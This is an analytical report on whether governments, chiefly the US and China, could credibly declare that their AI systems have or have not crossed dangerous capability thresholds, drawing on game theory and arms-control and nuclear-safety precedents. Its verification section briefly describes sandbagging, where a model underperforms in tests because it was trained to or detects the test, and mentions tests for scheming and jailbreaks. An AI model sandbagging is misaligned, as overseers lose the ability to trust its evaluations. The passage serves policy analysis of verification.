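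Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a rival builds defences to match its estimate. The declaring state wants that estimate to be 10 points too low, but not much lower, perhaps because looking very weak would invite pressure. If states reported a specific score, a state at 60 would report 50. The rival would learn to add 10, the state would then subtract 20, and soon the rival could learn nothing from the reported scores.

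With two bands divided at 70, however, a state has reason to answer truthfully. The rival takes "below 70" to mean 35, the average of that band, and "above 70" to mean 85. A state at 80 wants the rival to believe it is at 70. The truthful answer puts the rival's estimate 15 points away from that, while the false one puts it 35 points away.

But whether a state answers truthfully depends on where the line is. If the governments drew it at 50, a rival would estimate the state's level at 25 after a "no" and 75 after a "yes". A state at 55 would like the rival to believe 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75, so it would falsely answer "no". Governments will presumably draw their line where the danger begins, and a line there may give some states a reason to lie.

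How many bands can work depends on how far interests diverge. If the state wanted the estimate only 5 points too low, three bands would work. If it wanted 25 points or more, no message would be believable. Columbia University's lecture notes give the general theorem that every game of this kind has a maximum number of bands. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on cheap talk, parties with the same interests can tell each other everything, while parties whose gains are each other's losses can't usefully tell each other anything.

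The interests of the United States and China partly overlap, and how much probably depends on the subject. Neither gains if an amateur anywhere makes a biological weapon, so each has some reason to want the other well informed about that danger. In cyber operations, one side's advantage is more often the other's loss. A rival would therefore be wrong to give a "no" on biology and a "no" on cyber the same weight.

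### When silence counts as an answer

The analysis changes if a state can prove its claims. In Milgrom's model, a salesman may hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. A buyer who can tell that something is hidden assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently in 1981, according to Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025).

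Suppose five states have capability scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and each wants to look weak and can prove its score. If all stay silent, a rival assumes each has the average score, 60. The states at 20 and 40 then gain by publishing their proof. The average of the remaining three is 80, so the state at 60 publishes too. That raises the average to 90, so the state at 80 publishes, and the rival can infer that the one still silent has a score of 100.

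According to Duke University, this result requires that the audience know the sender has the information and that disclosure cost nothing. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI, because a government may not have tested its models properly, and proof could reveal military secrets or a company's methods.

A state can prove a "yes" by demonstrating the capability, but a "no" is much harder to prove. According to a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous capability. Silence is therefore more revealing from a state that wants to look strong, because that state could have proved a "yes" if it had the capability. A state that wants to look weak has no comparable way to prove a "no," so its silence reveals less.

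A government sometimes can't tell whether declaring a level "reached" would deter its rival or alarm it. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, argue that a sender in a similar position, unsure what the audience wants, may do best to say nothing. They cite research by Bederson and colleagues in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while those rated slightly lower did.

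A duty to update makes silence easier to interpret. If a state has issued a declaration every March and September for three years and then misses one, its rival learns something from the omission.

### When a state prefers to be doubted

A weak state may not want a rival to believe its "no". *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power known to be armed and a small power that may have developed advanced weapons and can refuse inspection. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed.

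Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opportunist gains 2 from any attack but also loses 10 if the target is armed. If it leaves an armed state alone, it loses 2. If p is the chance that the target is armed, attacking is worth 2 − 10p and holding back is worth −2p. The two are equal when p is 25%, so any higher chance deters the attack.

In the earlier example, a state that truthfully said "no" would have been worse off with a reputation for honesty than with one for lying. A "no" from a state with the 10% rate left the rival's estimate at 9%, well under 25%, so the opportunist would attack. The unreliable "no" left the estimate at 45%, so the opportunist would hold back.

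Baliga and Sjöström conclude that if inspectors always reveal the truth, a small power will try to arm, because being found unarmed is dangerous. It has less need to arm if doubt about whether it has weapons protects it. For some costs of weapons, every type of big power is therefore better off under ambiguity.

An armed state may also keep quiet, because revealing its weapons could provoke the attack it hoped to deter. In the model, there is a small chance that the small power is a "crazy" type that might share its weapons with terrorists, and a state that reveals its weapons may look like that type. If the big power is sufficiently afraid of a crazy type having weapons, armed states can stay silent. Otherwise, full disclosure is the only outcome, as in Grossman's model.

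Parts of this formal model fit AI well. Governments worry about what else a "yes" implies, for example that the other state is careless and thieves could steal its AI model. The formal model also lets the big power send messages. In one outcome, the only big powers that demand inspection are some of the opportunists, because hawks and doves would act the same way whatever it found. A state asked for a declaration could likewise infer that its answer matters to what the requester does next.

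The model's central mechanism fits AI less well. In the model, ambiguity reduces arming because weapons are worth having mainly for defence against attack. Companies build frontier models to sell them, and would go on doing so however safe their governments felt. Baliga and Sjöström also accept that ambiguity breaks down if the benefits of being known to have weapons, such as prestige, are too large, and much of the benefit to AI developers comes from publicity.

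The model also assumes a strong state facing a weak one, whereas the United States and China would each make declarations and receive the other's. It treats capability as something a state either has or lacks, and it assumes that inspections are perfect and nearly free. It therefore fits a small country's secret military programme much better than frontier AI developed by companies.

A second rival complicates the choice. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, considers a state with one adversary tempted to exploit its weakness and another tempted to strike first if it grows stronger. Whether ambiguity is the best policy depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A public declaration would reach both adversaries, which is an argument for making some declarations privately.

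### What the answer leaves out

Two states that both truthfully answer "no" may be at very different distances from the line. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test scores, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a state 5 points below a line would cross it in a little over four months, and a state 20 points below in about seventeen. The index measures general ability, so it can't be used to locate a line for weapons or cyberattacks, but two states answering "no" could also differ this much in how close they are to such a line.

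Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. A government told only that both countries' systems were below a given level would not know whether China was catching up.

A "yes" also leaves out how widely a model is used and who can get it. The same answer could cover a model that only twenty testers at a laboratory can use and one that a country's armed forces are running in ten thousand copies. Access matters as much as scale, because a company can monitor or withdraw a model behind its login, whereas anyone can keep a model they have downloaded. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a dangerous ability followed that average, governments that heard a "yes" about a closed model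 in March would have until about July to prepare for one that anybody could run.

### Two answers, three answers or dated bands

More detailed answers can supply some of this. Suppose the 50% chance that the state is below the level consists of a 20% chance that it will cross within six months and a 30% chance that it is further away. The rival could ask for one of three forms of declaration:

- "reached" or "not reached";
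- "reached", "cannot rule out" or "not reached";
- "reached", "possibly reached or expected within six months" or "more than six months away", with the date of the tests.

The next table gives invented rates at which states would choose each answer. When a middle answer is available, half of the states that would have given a false "no" choose it instead, as do some that would have said "reached".

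| True position | Starting chance | Two-way: not reached / reached | Three-way: not reached / cannot rule out / reached | Dated bands: over six months / possibly or within six months / reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six months below | 30% | 98 / 2 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 90 / 8 / 2 |
| Within six months of crossing | 20% | 98 / 2 | 40 / 58 / 2 | 20 / 78 / 2 |
| At or above the level | 50% | 10 / 90 | 5 / 35 / 60 | 5 / 35 / 60 |

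Bayes' rule then gives the rival's estimate after the most reassuring answer in each form. The last column shows what the estimate would be if a state above the level chose that answer 80% of the time.

| Form | Chance the state has reached the level | Chance it has, or will within six months | Chance it has reached the level, if 80% would hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| Three-way | 6% | 27% | 52% |
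| Dated bands | 7% | 19% | 56% |

If a state is fairly candid, more detailed answers are much more informative. A "no" on the two-way form still leaves an almost even chance that the state is over the line or about to cross it. Dated bands reduce that chance to about one in five. The middle answer on the three-way form is also informative, because it puts the chance of a crossing at 58%.

More detailed answers make things worse when the declaring state is deceitful. Honest states near the line move to the middle answer, while states that lie keep answering "not reached" and become a larger share of those giving that answer. In the three-way form, hearing "not reached" should then make the rival slightly more suspicious than it was before. A rival should perhaps ask for bands only from a state whose "no" it already partly believes. Bands also require the declaring state to disclose more, because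 an expected date reveals something about its developers' training plans.

### How quickly a "no" ages

In the same example, the declaration soon goes out of date. Six months after a truthful two-way "no", the states that were close have crossed, and the rival's estimate has risen from 9% to 46%. If the same proportion of the remaining states cross in the next six months, the estimate reaches 67% a year after the declaration. The rival would then be more worried than before it heard the declaration, though without one its estimate would have risen to 82%.

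A "no" stays informative for longer if the state also has a duty to report changes. If states that cross the line later give notice nine times out of ten, and states that lied at the start stay silent, then after six months without a notice the estimated chance that a state has crossed is about 19%, compared with 46% if there were no duty to report. Prompt notice may be more useful than a more elaborate declaration.

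Seventeen models led Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI puts their median time at the top at about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about seven times before a state updated an annual "no", and three or four times before it updated a half-yearly one.

Some of those changes meant little, because Epoch counts a new leader after any increase, even one within the margin of error, and a company can take the lead without coming closer to a particular danger. All the leaders were American, so the figure is a better guide to how quickly a US declaration would go out of date than to how quickly a Chinese one would.

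### What may follow a "yes"

Another government is likely to respond most calmly to a "yes" if both sides agreed on the response beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer describes if-then commitments, a kind of policy few companies had at the time. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. The primer's example is a model that could advise someone on making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The model crosses the line if its advice would give them a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%.

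A developer whose model reaches that line may deploy it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do this should not even keep the model. Because tests are imperfect, the safeguards can start when a model comes near the line.

Between governments, such a commitment would make a "yes" trigger steps planned in advance. Governments wouldn't have to agree on how soon the danger will come, since one that thinks the level is decades away would expect the commitment to require little beyond testing. The weak point is an escape clause the primer suggests, in which a developer might reserve the right to stop complying if someone outside the arrangement is close to building a more capable model. If two governments wrote that into their policies, a "yes" from a third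 could release both from their limits.

A "yes" can also prompt useful precautions without negotiation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software vulnerabilities reached a record after Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The timing doesn't prove that the announcement caused the rise, but after a warning about cyber capabilities, a government would hope to see people find and repair flaws.

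A less welcome response is to race faster. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who would each prefer that neither acquired new weapons, but who will arm if they expect the other to. Under some conditions, fear alone can make a race certain, even though very few players want weapons whatever the other does. If such players are rare enough, talking can bring the chance of a race close to zero, although neither side can prove what it says. This is one of the better arguments for an unverified "no". A "yes" removes that reassurance, and the other government may conclude that restraint has already failed.

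The most dangerous response would be sabotage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a world in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. They rate the risk of war in that world as high, and think it would be stable only if governments can observe and interfere with each other's projects. Governments may be able to do both while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change.

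Declarations would add to that visibility. A believable "no" could persuade a government that it had no need to act. "Expected within six months" could persuade the same government to act at once, since disrupting a training run is easier than destroying every copy of a finished model. Similarly, Baliga and Sjöström noted in 2008 that a state may be open to attack when it has completed only some of the steps towards a weapon, but safe once it has finished. A state could therefore be most afraid to say that it expects to cross a level soon, even though that answer would give a rival the most useful warning.

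### The case for so short an answer

The simplicity of a yes-or-no declaration is a considerable advantage, because ministers can understand it and officials can compare this year's with last year's. It also reveals less than test results would. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that even test results can show what a model does with less risk of exposing how its developers built it.

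A declaration also creates a record. Shoker and colleagues point out that lying is easier when there are no agreed rules to provide the language for "naming and shaming". If a government has signed the statement "no covered system has reached Level B", its rival can compare that statement with any later leak, defector's account or incident. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable claims as two ends of a range, and the record moves a declaration somewhat closer to a provable claim. If each false half-yearly statement had a 5% chance of exposure, a government that lied for five years would have about a 40% chance of being caught.

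But exposure deters a government only if it expects to be harmed by it. A government about to gain a decisive military advantage might accept the embarrassment, and one already under heavy sanctions might have little reputation left to lose. A contradiction is also hard to establish if the declaration is vague or claims only moderate confidence, because the government can say, sometimes truthfully, that its testers made an honest mistake.

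## How yes-or-no declarations have fared in arms control and nuclear safety

The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to answer a yes-or-no question about a dangerous capability. It has banned chemical weapons since 1997, and almost every state belongs to it. *Article III*, as published online by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, requires each state to declare whether it owns or possesses any chemical weapons, and whether there are any in places it controls, within 30 days after the convention takes effect for it.

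The article's scope is wide, and it makes no exception for the armed forces. A state must list any chemical weapons production plants it has had since 1 January 1946, and the laboratories it has used mainly to develop such weapons. It may leave out weapons that were buried before 1977 and remain buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. The article is weaker on updates, because only its clause on riot control agents, such as tear gas, sets a deadline (30 days) for reporting a change.

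### What follows a "yes" and how a state can challenge a "no"

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that answers "yes" when asked whether it has chemical weapons must give their location, total quantity and detailed inventory, with a plan for destroying them. Article I obliges the state to destroy them all (text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2000). OPCW inspectors check the inventory on site and watch the destruction. Eight states have answered "yes". Declared stocks totalled 72,304 tonnes by August 2025, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a simulated UN conference.

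A "no" brings much less scrutiny than a "yes". Inspectors visit some civilian chemical plants, but they don't routinely search military bases. Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's answer can ask for an explanation directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states. The other state has 10 days to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the doubting state can ask for more detail, and the Council can have a group of experts examine the evidence.

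The doubting state can also request a challenge inspection anywhere in the other's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state may still shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

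On paper, this is a very strong right to check a "no" declaration, but no state is known to have used it. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence and risks a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. It answered "yes" and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports. An international operation destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

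When Syria declared its chemical weapons, it was also claiming to have no others, and inspectors soon doubted that claim. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that staff had raised 26 issues since 2014, of which seven were resolved. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. Assad's government amended its declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare all its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights.

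The law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection would have been lawful and less dangerous than the airstrikes. But it is doubtful that inspectors would have found the weapons, since Assad's government could have moved them or made the roads unsafe.

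After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in and gave them documents. The OPCW had information that more than 100 sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work, besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reports for the Syrian state news agency that they included rockets of the type used in Ghouta and bombs of the type used in a 2017 attack. Syria then added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical for making nerve agents to its declaration.

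In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons confirmed destroyed in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) also reports that a team identified more suspected equipment in early November.

The OPCW had known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but not what was missing or where it was. The definition of a chemical weapon was the same in 2026 as in 2014. The difference was that Syria had a new government that offered access and records, and it took a civil war to bring that government to power.

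Even a willing government can't always make a complete declaration. Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the new government took over. Russia's delegate was not convinced by the bombs and accused the OPCW of assigning blame without an adequate investigation, according to the United Nations' summary of a Security Council meeting, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

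### Libya's second stock

Libya's declaration seemed more credible than Syria's. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In March 2004 it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 1,000 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons, and over 3,500 empty bombs. American and British experts had already visited its sites, and it had handed over nuclear equipment, so governments had good reason to believe the declaration, and most of it was true.

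In November 2011, after Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new authorities declared a further stock of chemical weapons, which inspectors confirmed on a visit in January 2012. It was mostly several hundred artillery shells, which together held less than two tonnes of mustard agent.

Gaddafi hid less than a tenth as much mustard agent, by weight, as he declared. But the declared agent was in storage containers and the declared bombs were empty, while the hidden shells were already filled. So a declaration can be about 90% complete and still leave out the weapons that are easiest to use. An AI declaration that covered 19 of a country's 20 best models would have the same flaw if the missing one were the strongest.

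Libya's declaration was believable because the country gave inspectors access and seemed candid, but the inspectors mainly checked the sites that Libya showed them. A later Libyan government revealed that shells had been hidden.

A state can also give a wrong answer by mistake. In 2003 Albania declared about 16 tonnes of chemical agent that it had found in old bunkers, years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. An earlier communist government had acquired the weapons, and its successors had apparently lost track of them.

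### Iraq's denial

Iraq had the reverse problem, because other governments rejected a "no" that was mostly true. In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons programmes. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages and declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, found little new evidence in those pages. One open question was what had happened to 6,500 chemical bombs. Iraq had earlier claimed to have used 19,500, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped about 13,000 between 1983 and 1988. Blix said Iraq had not accounted for the difference, but he did not claim that the bombs still existed.

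Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when the evidence against it became too strong. That record made every gap in its later declarations look worse. Governments that expected Iraq to say "no" whatever the truth had little reason to change their estimates when it did.

Iraq let UN inspectors return in late November 2002, and they carried out more than 700 inspections before leaving the following March. They found no stockpile, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

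Iraq destroyed its weapons without witnesses, and with them the best evidence that it had disarmed. In early 2003, Iraqi workers were digging up bomb fragments to show inspectors what had happened twelve years earlier. The Survey Group did find a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells, so Iraq's "no" was not literally true. If two governments want a threshold declaration to remain valid despite trivial exceptions, they need to specify in advance how large an exception makes it false.

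### South Africa's production records

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built six nuclear devices and dismantled them all before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The list of nuclear material that South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later in 1991 did not mention the devices, and did not have to, because they no longer existed. This declaration was accurate but left out what other governments most wanted to know.

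The South African government had destroyed the weapon designs, so inspectors checked its account against uranium production instead. South Africa had enriched the uranium for its devices in a single pilot plant, and the plant's daily operating records had survived. The IAEA used these records to estimate how much weapons-usable uranium the plant could have made, then compared the estimate with the declared stock.

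The check works because enrichment only sorts uranium. It doesn't create any. Natural uranium contains 0.711% of the isotope uranium-235, and the plant divides it into a richer product and a poorer waste. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant took in 10,000 kg of natural uranium and left waste containing 0.3% uranium-235. If the product contained 90%, the plant must have made

10,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (90 − 0.3) = 45.8 kg

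If the state declared only 30 kg, inspectors would ask about the other 16 kg. To hide it, the state would have to forge the figures for the uranium that went in, the waste, or both, and make the false figures match the stored material.

South Africa's figures did not balance at first, and the inspectors needed months to explain the difference. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa had also invited the inspectors to visit any relevant site, and they examined the shafts it had drilled for nuclear tests. De Klerk's government had a reason to be open because it wanted to end the country's isolation. The inspectors still couldn't prove that nothing was missing, since small errors add up over years of production, but several kinds of evidence were consistent with the declaration.

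### Fukushima and the nuclear event scale

Chemical and nuclear weapons declarations concern what a state has. Governments also rate the severity of accidents, which is closer to declaring a risk level. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It runs from level 1, a minor anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The country where the event happens chooses the rating.

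After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant lost power and began to melt down. Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident level 4 on 12 March, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. The later ratings covered more reactors and used better estimates of the radiation released.

The top level has a fairly precise definition. An accident reaches it if the radioactive release is equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels (a measure of how many atoms decay each second) of iodine-131. In April the regulator estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, and a separate Japanese safety commission estimated it at 630,000. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.7, but both were far above the threshold. Most of the material had escaped in March, so the accident had met the definition of level 7 weeks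 before Japan gave it that rating.

Foreign governments assessed the Fukushima accident without waiting for Japan's rating. By 15 March France's nuclear safety authority considered it a level 6 accident. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, while Japan's evacuation zone extended only 20 km. Monitoring stations abroad soon detected radiation from the plant, so Japan could not have maintained a false rating for long even if it had wanted to.

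The delay doesn't prove that Japan was hiding anything. The plant's instruments had failed, its staff couldn't reach the reactors, and a higher level didn't trigger any penalty. A state could likewise be late in declaring an AI level simply because its testers don't know enough yet, so reducing the consequences of a "yes" would remove only some of the delay. It would help more if the state labelled its early answer as provisional and gave the range of levels the evidence allowed.

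The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale stops at level 7. The accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are both rated level 7, although Japan's regulator estimated that Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material. Similarly, once a state's AI models have reached the highest level in an agreement, its declarations won't show how far beyond that level they go.

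### A health emergency with only two answers

Under World Health Organization (WHO) rules in force since 2007, the director-general either declares a "public health emergency of international concern" or does not, on the advice of an expert committee. To declare one, the director-general must judge that the event is extraordinary, poses a risk to other countries through international spread, and may require a coordinated response.

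The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus in China and could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Some members thought it was too early, partly because the only choices were yes and no, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. Confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800 in that week. The committee had also declined three times to recommend an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before doing so in July 2019.

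Nobody had to lie for those answers to mislead, since a "no" covered both harmless outbreaks and ones a week short of an emergency.

In June 2024, member states agreed on amendments that added a new tier, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency in which a disease has spread widely or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems, and could cause substantial social and economic disruption. The new tier separates a global catastrophe from a serious regional outbreak, but it doesn't give the early warning that the committee had wanted in January 2020. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

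The WHO's declaration has an advantage over a threshold declaration because the country with the outbreak doesn't decide whether to make it. But the committee depends on that country for much of its information, and a government may fear that other states will restrict travel and trade if it reports frankly.

### Which of these supports AI has

South Africa had records to back its declaration, gave inspectors access and wanted to be believed. Iraq also gave access, but it had too few records and a bad reputation. An AI declaration would be backed by some of the same things, depending on which models it covered.

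| Support | Released models | Models used only inside a company | Military models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Few, but anyone can see what the model does | Chips and power use, which reveal little about ability | The same, possibly disguised |
| Access | A rival can test the model as a customer | Only people the developer admits | Probably none |
| Records | System cards and some published results | Detailed test and training logs | Secret |

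AI compares worst with chemical weapons and nuclear accidents in the physical traces it leaves. OPCW laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products in decaying barrels buried in Syria, but a developer that deletes a model may leave nothing comparable. A state that really has deleted a model would be in Iraq's position, trying to prove that no copy remains. A dangerous model also emits nothing that neighbouring states could measure, whereas Japan's neighbours could measure radiation.

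A rival state has good access only to released models, and even then it gets the version with safeguards. Access to other models would have to be negotiated, and inspectors who see only what the state offers can miss a lot, as they did with Libya's undeclared chemical shells.

Records are more promising because companies automatically log much of what happens when they train and test a model, probably in more detail than South Africa's enrichment plant recorded its work. But South Africa's records were convincing because the amount of uranium going into the plant limited how much enriched uranium could come out. Computing power does not determine what a model can do, because developers use it more efficiently every year, so an inspector who confirmed every chip and every hour of training could still badly misjudge the model's abilities.

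A reputation for accurate declarations takes longest to build, and neither the United States nor China has a record of declaring AI levels to the other. If they began by declaring the levels of released models, each could catch some of the other's mistakes. A few years of accurate statements might then make a later "no" about hidden models somewhat more believable. But a state could also tell the truth about models that others can test and lie about the rest. Syria did something similar with its chemical weapons when it gave up 1,300 tonnes and kept some of its bombs.

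### Composition and judgement

One objection to all these comparisons is that a chemical agent such as sarin is defined by its composition, which a laboratory can identify, whereas an AI level is defined by judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a model gives "significant" help to a person making a weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by both effect and intended use. Its definition of a toxic chemical, in the copy on the University of Oslo's *chemical weapons* page, covers any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical counts as a weapon if it is intended for use as one, even if it appears on none of the treaty's lists. Chlorine, for example, is an ordinary industrial product in a water treatment plant but a chemical weapon if an army plans to drop it on a town.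 When the Executive Council told Syria in 2020 to declare its chlorine, the Council had to exclude chlorine intended for permitted purposes.

Applying the definition can take months. By May 2026 the OPCW had visited at least four Syrian sites that "could be declarable", but it needed to do more work to decide whether they were. Libya's new authorities asked the OPCW to determine whether shells they had found were chemical munitions. States have therefore accepted for almost thirty years a yes-or-no declaration that depends partly on judgement.

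The objection is stronger on measurement. Competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains sarin, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree because one tried harder or gave it better tools. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an agreed body to settle hard cases, and AI has no equivalent.

Disagreement between estimates matters more when a system is close to the threshold. Japan's two estimates of the Fukushima release differed by 70%, but both put the accident at level 7. Anthropic's estimate of its research acceleration was 1.88 against a threshold of 2, so a much smaller disagreement could change the answer. Governments could reduce the problem by choosing thresholds that most current models are clearly above or below. But as models improve, some will come close to any threshold, and that is when the answer will depend most on judgement and a rival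 will most want to know it.

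## How far a declaration could be checked

A state can make three kinds of threshold declaration. A notice on crossing states that a particular model has reached a level, a system card usually states that a particular model has not, and the regular half-yearly statement declares that none of the state's covered systems has. The last kind would reassure a rival most and is by far the hardest to check.

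### What each claim needs

A state can prove that a model has crossed a capability level by demonstrating it. The rival's experts bring tasks they have kept secret and watch the model complete them. The state could cheat by having specialists supply the answers, but secret tasks and a computer that both sides have examined would make that difficult. Even a poor tester is unlikely to get a success out of a model that lacks the ability. For weapons capabilities, the experts would have to use harmless proxy tasks and agree that these were close enough to the real tasks.

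A declaration that a model has not crossed a level is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Suppose a model fails a task in all 60 attempts. A model with a 5% success rate would do the same in about one in twenty such tests, so the testers can't confidently rule out a success rate of almost 5%. At that rate, a thief with a copy of the model who made 60 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would let the testers rule out lower success rates, but only if they use the model as skilfully as the thief would. They also have to allow for sandbagging, where a model does worse in a test than it could, either because its developer trained it to or because it detects the test.

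To confirm a declaration that no model has crossed a level, inspectors also need to know that the state isn't hiding one that has. Suppose they test every model the state shows them without error, but think there is a 10% chance that it is hiding a stronger one that has crossed the level. They can be at most 90% confident in the declaration, and better tests won't raise that figure, because testing known models doesn't reveal hidden ones. If the state shows them 12 models and each "not reached" finding has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, their confidence falls to about 62%. The real figure would probably be higher, because errors tend to occur together and most models are obviously too weak to matter.

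### Testing from outside

A rival can test another country's released models without asking permission, by signing up as a customer or, if a model is open-weight, downloading it. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure through a customer account shows much less, because safeguards may have blocked the request. Governments can also cut off foreign customers, as the US government did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

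Open weights are much better evidence, since testers can remove the model's refusals and test it for as long as they like. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, while American developers mostly don't. The United States can therefore check China's released models more thoroughly than China can check American ones.

Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, have each run their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and OpenAI published the results in August 2025. OpenAI tested for problems such as hallucination, scheming and vulnerability to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), so its tests give little evidence of whether a model could help with weapons. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results, so the exercise did not cover its newest model.

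Government institutes could test models together, as the American and British institutes did in late 2024 with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In such a test, two governments would agree on the tasks, the scoring and how much effort to put into elicitation. The developer would supply a model without its safeguards, and staff from both countries would see the result.

Allies can check each other's declarations much more easily than rivals can. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons reveals which steps its writers think are hardest, so sharing it could spread dangerous knowledge. A developer that had seen the questions could also train a model to fail them. Washington and Beijing could start more modestly by having their institutes test the same open-weight model and compare scores. If one got 40% and the other 25%, the difference would have to come from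 how they ran or scored the tests. Each would learn how much to trust the other's declaration that a level was "not reached", without revealing a secret model.

### Evaluators inside the company

Neither method can check models that a company keeps to itself. An embedded evaluator might be able to, because this outside assessor works inside an AI developer and has continuing access much like that of its staff.

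Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model saved shortly before release. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that this is too late. The developer may already have used the model internally for months, and the danger depends partly on how well it monitors that use. Apollo adds that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

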